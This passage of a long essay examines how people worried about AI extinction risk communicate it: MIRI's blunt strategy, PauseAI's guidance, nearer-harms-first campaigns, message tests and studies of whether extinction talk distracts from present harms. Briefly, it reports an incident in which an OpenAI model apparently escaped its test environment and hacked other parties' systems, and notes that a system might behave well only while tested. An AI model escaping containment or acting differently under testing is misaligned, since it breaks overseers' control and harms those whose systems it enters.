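For years most of the largest technology companies played down the danger of AI, which is also not what we would expect if talk of extinction sold products. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg described the fear of an AI takeover as more hysterical than valid. In 2023 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who has profited from AI as much as anyone, told a worried *New Yorker* writer that AI worked much like a microwave oven. Altman spoke about extinction most freely before OpenAI had anything to sell. According to Yudkowsky and Soares,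 he didn't mention it in his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed concerns including privacy, disinformation and economic effects. Leaders of the laboratories have issued stronger warnings since then, and their motives may be different.

A company can benefit from a warning even if its leaders believe it. The essay concedes that some senior people in the industry may be sincere, and that nobody can prove what they intend. It asks governments to consult a wider range of experts instead of planning around Altman's predictions. That advice would be sensible even if every executive were honest.

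Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we can't work out how a superintelligence would behave from anyone's motive for warning about it. An umbrella seller has a reason to predict rain, but it may rain anyway, and the way to find out is to look at the sky. They add that they and others were warning about AI years before these companies existed, and had no products to sell. They also mention people outside the industry, such as Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%.

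The reply is correct about the danger itself, but many listeners can't check the evidence themselves. Someone who knows only the short version of the argument has to rely on experts, and she can reasonably give less weight to those who own shares in AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that asking about money can help a little in judging how far to trust executives. Warnings from independent academics or people who have left the industry should therefore persuade her more than an executive's.

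If the critics are right that danger sells, their point also supports the view that warnings feed the race. An investor may fund a laboratory because a frightened campaigner has convinced him that AI will be extremely powerful. The laboratory gets the same amount whether the campaigner was sincere or the company's publicity department wrote the speech.

### Public warnings and private persuasion

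The people who started and funded the AI laboratories did not get the idea from headlines, although that history is often cited as a reason not to alarm the public. Hassabis and Legg met Thiel at a specialist conference, and Altman, Musk and Amodei heard Yudkowsky and Soares's objections directly. These were long conversations with intelligent people who already knew the subject, which is the kind of outreach that the fidelity model recommends. If one listener in a hundred is likely to found a laboratory, that listener is much easier to find among technology investors than among people who watch the evening news.

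Conveying warnings faithfully would remedy the problem that Anthis and colleagues describe, in which the call for regulation gets lost. It wouldn't have helped with Altman, who had recommended Bostrom's book and heard the objections to his plan. He believed that someone would build the technology regardless, and that he could do it more responsibly than Google. Changing his mind would have required showing him that development could be stopped, and in 2015 no government was considering a halt. If public concern moves governments, a large audience of voters might change that more easily than a small audience of entrepreneurs could.

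Public writing still played a part. Ordinary bookshops sold *Superintelligence*, and Musk praised it to his many followers. Some engineers may have joined a laboratory because they read about the danger online, but no one has counted them. It is therefore more useful to ask who is likely to be listening and what they can do than whether the outreach is public or private. A book aimed at technically minded readers may carry more risk than a television programme, even though it explains the argument far better.

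The risk that warnings will attract investment has also fallen over time. Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind when hardly anyone would fund such work. A warning could make a large difference then because most investors had never considered AGI. Today they constantly hear about it from AI companies, so they will learn very little from another warning.

Governments may be the exception. *AGI Hype* claims that officials who come to fear AGI often support stronger regulation at first but end up giving safety lower priority, because they see AGI as a strategic asset in competition with other countries. A president who has only recently grasped how powerful AI might become could respond to a warning by funding a national project to build it first. But the same president could negotiate an international halt, which no laboratory founder has the power to do.

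## The case for telling everyone plainly

If governments alone can stop the race, somebody has to persuade them. Some people who fear superintelligence think this requires telling as many people as possible their whole conclusion, including the part about extinction, even if many of them laugh at first.

MIRI is the best-known organisation to argue for telling everyone plainly about AI risk, although for most of its history it focused on research and spoke mainly to technical people. In late 2020 it admitted that its latest research programme had largely failed, and its leaders came to doubt that anyone else would solve alignment in time. Then ChatGPT appeared, and politicians and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and his article was the magazine's most visited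 page for a week. Having lost hope in research but gained a little hope in persuasion, MIRI turned to public communication. One staff member disagreed, arguing that technical evidence aimed at government scientists and laboratory managers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public.

### A worldwide halt, and no softening

The single objective of MIRI's 2024 communications strategy is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. MIRI wants the halt to last only until people know how to safely build AI smarter than themselves, and says it would be tragic if they never built it. It also makes a smaller request for an "off-switch", meaning the international controls on computing power and the procedures that governments would need if they later decided to stop development.

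Politicians usually form coalitions by trading concessions. MIRI expects this process to weaken most laws meant to prevent extinction until they are useless. It thinks legislators will pass a strong enough law only if they understand that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Its main audience is therefore policymakers and their staff, followed by the people who advise them, especially on national security. It also wants to reach the public, because elected politicians try to please voters. MIRI doesn't expect to convince most AI experts, but it wants to keep arguing with technical people because they can hold it to a high standard.

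Several people advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, and it refused. Many other organisations were already bargaining and building coalitions, and according to MIRI, many of their staff agreed with it in private but gave the public a weaker version of their views. MIRI thinks audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Above all, it doubts that a mild message could win support for the drastic measure it proposes. It accepts that people may discount what it says or stop inviting it to meetings, and hopes that a reputation for honesty will be worth more in the end.

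### From private belief to public halt

The argument for speaking plainly has four premises:

1. Only governments can halt frontier AI development everywhere.
2. Governments won't do so without public backing.
3. The public won't give its backing unless it knows how worried many experts are.
4. Softened statements hide how worried they are.

The first is the easiest to accept, because a company that stops alone falls behind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who no longer think they can safely slow the race by themselves and want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint.

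The second claim, that a halt to frontier AI would need mass public support, is less certain. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, a guide for its campaigners, cites the ban on blinding laser weapons as proof that international regulation is possible. Governments agreed to that ban in 1995 without a mass movement demanding it. But hardly anyone was making money from blinding lasers, whereas a halt to frontier AI would hurt some of the world's richest companies, so politicians would probably need much more public support to impose one.

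The forum post *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives figures for the third premise. Of 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI, only one mentioned "takeover", and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risk. The post estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. This estimate is the author's own, and the submissions show what organisations chose to write rather than what officials know. The post also criticises funders for treating repetition of the message as a waste, although people rarely take in an unfamiliar danger the first time they hear of it.

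The fourth premise shows only that somebody has to speak plainly, which is a weaker conclusion than some campaigners draw from it. If a scientist who fears extinction talks only about terrorists, her listeners will assume that terrorists are the worst thing she fears. PauseAI tells its campaigners not to censor themselves for tactical reasons, because if every organisation censored itself, nobody would be left to tell the truth. But blunt and diplomatic campaigners might achieve more together than either would alone, and MIRI chose bluntness partly because other groups were already being diplomatic.

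Soares wants the diplomats to speak plainly too. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, he argues that people notice when a speaker pushes an argument she privately considers secondary, and trust her less. In his experience, politicians respond better to a frank conversation about superintelligence. He adds that measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to stop a superintelligence, and that there may be no time to introduce the subject gradually.

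### Knowing what other people know

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares describes a dinner where he encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought about AI. The boldest suggestion was that future systems might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought the process could start within three years. Soares can't share all the details, and he reports the objection that officials may say what they think their supporters want to hear. But if the official meant what he said, the people lobbying him had been hiding a fear he already shared.

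Even when everyone knows about a danger, people may fail to act because they don't know that others know. Something is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose a scientist privately warns three senators, Ann, Ben and Carla, about superintelligence, and convinces all three. Each would support a halt if the other two did, but would look foolish proposing it alone. None of them acts, because none knows that the others share the worry. Now suppose the scientist tells Ann that Ben and Carla are convinced too. Ann still expects them to stay quiet, because they don't know that she agrees with them. Finally, suppose all three say at a public hearing that the scientist has convinced them. Nobody has learned anything new about AI, but the three senators can now act together.

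A hearing helps only if the hidden support exists, because speaking publicly can also expose weak support. If Ben used the hearing to say he found the warning silly, Ann and Carla would learn that they didn't have his vote, and they might become less willing to act.

In 2025 Soares wrote that several members of Congress had praised the book privately but none would yet endorse it publicly. Politicians have since become more outspoken. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an online forum on the existential threat from AI and complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Colleagues who privately agree with them but are nervous about saying so now know they would not be the first.

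Softened statements can also create common knowledge. In 2026, employees of leading AI laboratories published an open letter asking for the ability to control the pace of development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would have been more explicit about existential risk, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* he praised the letter for striking nearly the best possible balance between its content and who would sign it. He also took it as strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought. A blunter letter would have revealed a stronger belief, but fewer people would probably have signed it.

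### The audience still open to persuasion

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy* gives another reason to address the public. It claims that almost all the academics and machine-learning researchers who care about the question have already decided what they want to believe, so more frightening papers and demonstrations won't change their minds. Most of the public has heard too little to have taken a side.

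One reader replied that researchers change their minds all the time. He thought sceptics could reasonably wait for better demonstrations, since today's differ in several ways from the real danger and better ones should come as systems improve. If so, it would be a mistake to stop gathering evidence and campaign instead. Another reader, the founder of a group that informs the public about existential risk, thought the post underrated the internet, since interviews about the danger had reached millions of people. His group's research suggested that the best messenger was a leading AI professor speaking through a trusted media outlet.

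People who have not taken a side on superintelligence may still have strong feelings about AI. One reader described workers whose bosses make them use AI tools that don't work well, then raise their targets, citing a study as evidence that the tools would make them more productive. A campaigner who tells these workers that AI is improving extremely fast sounds like their boss. The workers may believe both that AI is a scam and that it will take their jobs.

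The post's author and an organiser of PauseAI's protests agreed that the public mattered most, but they disagreed about how to begin. The protests in San Francisco were drawing 25 to 40 people at the time. The author worried that people who first met the idea at a small protest would associate it with cranks, and that the laboratories would encourage this association. The organiser said he had no evidence for this. When he asked for evidence that small protests help, she replied that no good data existed and that she trusted her own understanding of social change.

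### What PauseAI tells its campaigners

In its guide, PauseAI asks campaigners to use simple language and to show that they are worried or angry, since an audience is unlikely to be alarmed by someone who seems calm. It also asks them to explain that AI needn't be conscious to be dangerous, offer hope that people can still prevent a disaster, and avoid party politics and rumours.

PauseAI and MIRI both reject self-censorship, but they mean different things by plain speech. PauseAI's guide tells campaigners to defer to experts, emphasise uncertainty, and say there is a significant chance of things going wrong soon, not that AI will take over. MIRI says what its leaders believe, and they are much more certain than most experts. A PauseAI volunteer can therefore be completely honest without defending Yudkowsky's probabilities.

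### A short book and a long supplement

MIRI's 2024 plan included a short, powerful book for the general public and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* follows this plan closely. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that the first part gives the basic case, the second tells a story of how disaster might happen, and the third discusses what to do. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a newspaper profile of Yudkowsky, calls the book a distilled version of what its authors had been telling AI insiders for years. The book's website answers further objections at length and includes a draft treaty.

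MIRI also limits detail, but it keeps the conclusion and leaves out some of the reasons and qualifications. It distinguishes "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which should stay useful for years. Someone might see Soares on television, look up the website and then follow MIRI for news. This answers people who insist on careful channels, provided enough viewers go on to read something longer.

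The title's six words come close to Raemon's limit of five and still include a condition. The book's full claim adds a second condition, that the superintelligence is built with something like current techniques and current understanding. People who see only the title will miss this second condition and the authors' hope that humanity might one day build superintelligence safely.

The book's place on the bestseller lists doesn't show how many newcomers it reached. MIRI had asked supporters to order copies in advance to get it onto the lists, and MIRI (2026) admits that the book might never have made them without that help. MIRI also spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from sales.

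The endorsements are more informative, because Soares described how he and Yudkowsky collected them. They approached seven national security professionals before publication. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, also recommended it. However, few of the celebrities they cold-emailed replied, and most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they asked declined to comment.

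Reviewers disagreed about the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* said that the only question worth asking about such a book was whether its claim was correct. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier found it more accessible and up to date but was critical of it overall. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text that critics could answer, so they chose this book as their target. They run Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their essay suggests that plain speech helps by giving opponents something definite to attack and letting the public compare the two sides.

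In an end-of-year fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) said that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, and that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive. It also said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. The members of Congress spoke privately, so outsiders cannot check what they said, and MIRI reported their comments while asking for donations.

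MIRI's aim hasn't changed since then, but its methods have. MIRI (2025) promised a year of experiments in reaching new audiences. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes MIRI's new daily news service, which also covers jobs, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes this will make readers who know nothing about existential risk more willing to listen to MIRI about it. The approach borrows from people who would speak about nearer harms first, but MIRI still states its fear of extinction openly. The announcement also advertised a protest march, although MIRI's 2024 strategy had left protests to others. In December 2026 MIRI still described superintelligence as an extinction threat in the summaries on its website, and wrote there that the global conversation had begun.

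Other campaigners were asking for much the same thing. Miotti (2026) wrote in *Time*, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, that governments shouldn't wait for another warning shot. He leads ControlAI, a campaign group that also names extinction first and asks for a ban on superintelligence.

### Whether certainty costs credibility

Yudkowsky once told a New York Times reporter that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. A listener can dismiss that number without considering the argument, especially if she learns that Yudkowsky has been wrong before. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) reminded Guardian readers that Yudkowsky had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, and noted that many other predictions of catastrophe have failed. But he conceded that somebody can be overconfident, inconsistent and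 habitually gloomy and still be right.

Some of the difficulty comes from comparing answers to different questions. The book is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence with current methods, whereas many published estimates include the chance that nobody does. Suppose someone thinks that such a system would kill everyone with 95% probability, and that there is a 60% chance of somebody building one within ten years:

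0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57

She could truthfully say 95% or 57%, depending on the question. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that in 2026 Soares put the chance of extinction within ten years above 50% and said it wasn't inevitable. That figure is compatible with the book's title, but people who hear both without an explanation may think he has changed his mind. A difference in the question can't easily explain Yudkowsky's 99.5%, which seems to leave almost no chance that anyone will prevent the disaster.

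A campaigner could avoid the problem by quoting a lower figure. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and one of the best-known AI researchers, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at about 10%. Most people would surely refuse to board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing. But the higher figure may matter if a government is deciding whether to race a rival. Imagine a callous one that gives victory a score of 100 and an agreed international halt a score of 40, and gives zero to both defeat and extinction. If it has a 70% chance of winning, the race is worth:

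0.7 × (1 − risk of extinction) × 100

At a 10% risk the race scores 63, so the government prefers it to the halt. At 95% the race scores only 3.5. The halt becomes better once the risk exceeds about 43%. If the government scored extinction at −1,000 instead, racing at a 10% risk would score 63 − 100 = −37, and the government would choose the halt. These numbers are invented, but a 10% risk may be enough to persuade leaders who treat extinction as far worse than defeat. Other leaders might need to believe MIRI's stronger claim before they chose the halt.

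The case for speaking plainly does not justify exaggeration. Someone who believes the risk is 10% shouldn't say 95% to persuade politicians. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares shouldn't pretend to be unsure, although they can tell people how many experts disagree with them.

### Whether blunt warnings make bad policy

*AI pause governance advocacy might be net-negative* also raises the fear that warnings will push governments into the race, but it recommends being more candid about existential risk and proposing measures designed for it. The post argues that campaigners who hide their real concern may get rules that don't prevent a catastrophe.

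Soares makes a similar complaint about SB 1047, the Californian AI bill of 2024. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and include stricter rules. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it anyway. One of the drafters, a friend of his, thought a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought opponents saw it as needless regulation of an ordinary industry, because a law that mainly required annual safety reports from companies hardly looked like a response to the risk of extinction. He concedes that the outcome fitted both explanations. His friend was later surprised by how many prominent people had endorsed the book, but pointed out that although candour had worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

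Campaigners can be blunt about the danger and still be precise about the remedy. Soares wants to halt the training of general-purpose systems but let research continue on narrower ones, such as AI for treating cancer or driving cars safely. But someone who has seen only a frightening clip won't know this, and could support a ban that is too broad or a law that is too weak.

A few people might also turn to violence. Transformer wrote that the attack in 2026 drew on the same writings about doom that inspired Altman to found OpenAI, and that some opponents of AI celebrated it while people in AI safety condemned it. Nobody knows whether a gentler message would have prevented it. The attack makes PauseAI's advice to offer people hope and something peaceful to do more important.

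### Whether the experts' disagreement disappears

Campaigners who appeal to experts can make them sound more united than they are. The headline of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* says that top experts consider the extinction risk from AI to be "on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement on extinction compared the two only as priorities and gave no probability for either, but a visitor to the website could easily conclude that the experts had compared the odds.

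MIRI largely avoids this mistake by presenting its views as its own. PauseAI refers people to surveys of experts, which means accepting risk estimates well below Yudkowsky's. A campaigner could also say that some leading scientists expect a catastrophe, others consider the idea absurd, and nobody has shown which group is right. This is less memorable than "everyone dies", but a sceptic can't refute it by finding an expert who disagrees.

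The book's authors published an endorsement of this kind from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. He wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause human extinction, but added that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and that the authors' proposals for limiting the risk deserved serious consideration.

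## The case for speaking of nearer harms first

A voter can want governments to regulate AI without believing that it could kill her. She may already worry about her job, or about what a chatbot tells her son. Some people who fear superintelligence therefore want to talk to the public mainly about jobs, children and mental health, and leave the longer argument about extinction to specialists. They agree with MIRI that governments won't act without public pressure, but they doubt that talk of extinction will produce it.

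Speaking of nearer harms first is a deliberate limit on content, though not on audience. These campaigners want the largest audience they can get, but they share their greatest worry with hardly anyone in it.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues make the fullest case for this approach in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI; Blue State, a campaigning agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them, among others, to act.

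The argument depends on salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the problems people think important. Many people tell pollsters they favour strict rules for AI, but few rank it near the top, and lobbyists and officials usually decide issues of low salience. The 2023 statement on extinction made headlines, yet Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

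### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and worldview, and so play down or reject the message. On this account, most people would notice a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* but dismiss it.

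People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years, but someone who expects it to keep growing by the first year's amount will predict only 11 times. A story such as *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research, may therefore feel unrealistic even to a reader who accepts each step.

The third barrier is that people remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives, and nobody has encountered a superintelligence. Films offer a substitute, but they lead people to expect killer robots and a hero who defeats them.

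Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they inferred these mechanisms from research on other subjects, and that no experiment has shown them at work in warnings about AI. Some of their evidence counts against the first barrier. The suicide of a teenager is a powerful reminder of death, yet it attracted far more interest than talk of extinction. They also discuss *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, and say it moved the public because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. If so, people can face the thought of mass death when they have something to compare it with, and the lack of personal reference matters more than the fear of dying.

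### A survey in five countries

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Without prompting, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Among parents, 69% worried that their children might form a romantic relationship with an AI. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that most people see AI as one of many things making life less secure, rather than as a separate problem.

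These figures alone don't support speaking of nearer harms first. The same paper cites polls, including Seismic's own, in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as were worried about jobs. The case for talking about jobs therefore has to depend on which concerns people are willing to act on.

### The message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition.

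This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, if a message appears 1,000 times and people pick it as best 300 times and worst 200 times, its score is:

(300 − 200) ÷ 1,000 = +0.10

Jobs came first and children second. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so wording seemed to matter least for that theme. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and people more often picked the other three themes as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall. According to the paper's abstract, it did worst in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

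Mental health also scored badly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to campaign on it. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the average. Without that message, the theme scored about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues rank the themes in their text but give the scores only in charts, and the ranking alone doesn't show how large the differences were. The scores are also relative. Each win for one message is a loss for another, so some theme has to come last even if all 18 messages work. The test had no comparison group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether messages about extinction or jobs move people at all. Participants also didn't have to sign a petition, and no law depended on the result.

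The winning theme had a further problem. People in the focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and they often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

### Other tests of messages

The firm Engagious, which tests political messages, got a partly different result in the summer of 2026. It played scripts to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script for the first round, in late July, cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

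The second script, in August, replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked into other parties' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a sizeable effect and recommends always starting with current problems such as jobs and privacy, followed by the Hugging Face incident, then catastrophic risks, then specific laws.

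Engagious gives no scores or participant numbers, and it also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not account for the whole result. But if the result holds, people need a concrete example, and the danger itself can be large. Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test nine months before the Hugging Face incident, when campaigners had no comparable story about loss of control.

In Britain, Diffusion's *UK Compass* combined a survey of 2,774 adults with dial tests of five policy messages. Diffusion found that the most persuasive messages named who was responsible, what choice they were making, what was at stake and what to do about it. A message about extinction could include all four, although "everyone dies" alone covers only what is at stake.

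Other evidence suggests that people can respond to the larger danger directly. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, ran a pilot study in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more in favour of federal regulation. *Effective AI Outreach* reports that 52% were moderately or much more concerned after reading a single explanation of superintelligence. But people who have just read a warning can easily guess which answer its author wants. The study also didn't test the messages against each other, so a message could have persuaded people and still come last in a MaxDiff test. The same caveats apply to Kestin and Soares's report on a self-selected Harvard audience that heard Soares speak, where 96% of those who answered the second survey agreed that existential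 risk from AI should be a global priority.

Message tests also favour claims that persuade people, whether or not they are true. Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm, surveyed 6,594 people about AI in March. ITIF, a technology think tank, accuses the firm in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) of testing a false claim about the scale of job losses to see how far it would move voters towards the Democrats. ITIF accepts that people's economic worries are real. A campaigner who cares mainly about superintelligence could likewise choose claims for their persuasiveness, since she has little reason to check whether her unemployment figures are right. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies, but messages designed to help one party could change that.

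### Joining other people's causes

People who already have a grievance against AI can be allies as well as an audience for tested messages, as Transformer argued in *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In March 2026, a march against the AI race in San Francisco drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men, with signs full of inside jokes. Meanwhile, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives had reported raising more than $75 million.

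Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people worried about AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence without allies. He thinks the people most willing to fight are those AI is already hurting, such as graduates who can't find work and women humiliated by deepfakes. John Sherman, who campaigns on extinction risk, imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes his employer's new AI rules, a developer is building a data centre behind the local school, and nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT. Sherman would start with whichever of these worries the family has and take "side roads" to his main concern.

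The commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a movement would become an "omnicause", taking up everybody's complaints but dropping extinction when the law is written. He thinks the AI safety community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy popular movement could lose both. Transformer replies that existential risk already comes last among the public's worries about AI, so it may need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all. McCoy adds that Congress will pass some AI legislation anyway, and that the people who take part in the process will shape it.

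McCoy describes job losses and surveillance as symptoms of a disease, which is billionaires who answer to nobody. This links the concerns, but a publicly owned laboratory with an elected board could also lose control of a superintelligence. A coalition united by anger at billionaires might be satisfied once the laboratories changed owners, even though that risk would remain.

### Laws that stop at the nearer harm

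A law that protects jobs may do nothing about superintelligence. A government could pay for retraining, tax companies that replace staff with AI, or ban chatbots for children without slowing frontier AI. MIRI considers softened messages useless at best for much the same reason.

Trippenbach and colleagues take the objection seriously but reply that some rules can reduce both nearer harms and larger dangers. To prevent further suicides, a government might require companies to test systems before release, admit independent auditors, pay for the damage they cause and protect employees who report problems. Once the inspectors and legal powers exist, officials can use them against the larger dangers too. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security began as separate concerns and came together as environmental policy, though they offer this as an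 analogy, not a prediction. They also accept that campaigns could stall at age limits for chatbots or provoke companies to fight back.

Their example, however, is about suicide, and they don't show how worry about jobs, which did best in the test, would lead to safety testing. A worker who loses her job to a safe system has no reason to ask for more tests. Worry about children came second but fits the plan better, because parents and safety researchers both want to know what a system will do before a company releases it. Even then, tests designed to catch a chatbot that encourages self-harm might miss a system that behaves well only while people are testing it.

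The dial tests offer the coalition some support. Participants in Engagious's first round backed six proposed measures, including federal testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If voters will support these rules anyway, campaigners may not need to convince them about extinction first. But the six measures did not include a halt to frontier AI development, and more drastic measures are harder to justify by pointing to jobs or privacy.

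### When the larger aim emerges

People who joined a campaign about jobs may feel misled when they learn of its larger aim, especially if opponents reveal it first. A company could also tell the public that a children's safety campaign with such an aim was a front.

Recruits may also never come to care about extinction. One PauseAI campaigner had expected people who joined for other reasons to take up that concern later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. After about a year the campaigner gave up the idea. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI had shared PauseAI's material, and nobody responded. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, another organiser estimates that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances, and sees a real danger of PauseAI becoming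 a general anti-AI group. To prevent this, PauseAI keeps extinction at the centre of what it tells politicians and journalists.

Being open from the start would remove much of the danger that audiences will feel deceived. Sherman talks about data centres but says publicly that extinction is his main worry. Engagious recommends talking about jobs first and catastrophic risk a few minutes later, which leaves the audience no time to feel deceived. "Nearer harms first" can mean the first part of a speech or the first several years of a campaign. The objection about trust applies mainly to the years-long version, which also leaves the full argument to specialists.

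### Critics who think extinction is a distraction

Some people want the public to hear more about present harms and less about extinction because they consider talk of extinction speculative or a distraction, and they are not hiding a larger aim. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm.

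Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give a more developed version for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but make three complaints about how others reason about them. People treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable, when societies could choose which systems to build. They present personal judgements of its probability as measurements. And if a 1% chance of extinction is multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, it will outweigh any violation of rights today.

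The complaint about probabilities is fair, since even Carlsmith called his estimate unstable. The other complaints apply to some people more than to others. Müller and Spielkamp cite Yudkowsky as a pessimist who treats superintelligence as inevitable, but he asks for a worldwide halt, which would make no sense if nobody could prevent superintelligence. The arithmetic also works without counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who accepts the 1% has reason to worry about people alive today.

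Müller and Spielkamp also argue that speculation about future disasters takes attention and money away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this claim into steps and questions each one. For the claim to hold, talk of extinction must cause something, such as hype and investment, that draws people away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction, and a company that attracts more investment may face more scrutiny of its present conduct.

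### Testing the distraction claim

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether the distraction occurs in people's minds. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All were American except 1,500 British participants in the second. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed only in content.

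Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read headlines about existential risk with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

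| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
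| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for immediate harm should be negative. The only negative figure is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

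These results also bear on the three proposed barriers. People who read about a threat to humanity became more inclined to think AI could cause one, whereas under terror management theory we would expect them to reject the idea. The effect was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether it lasted.

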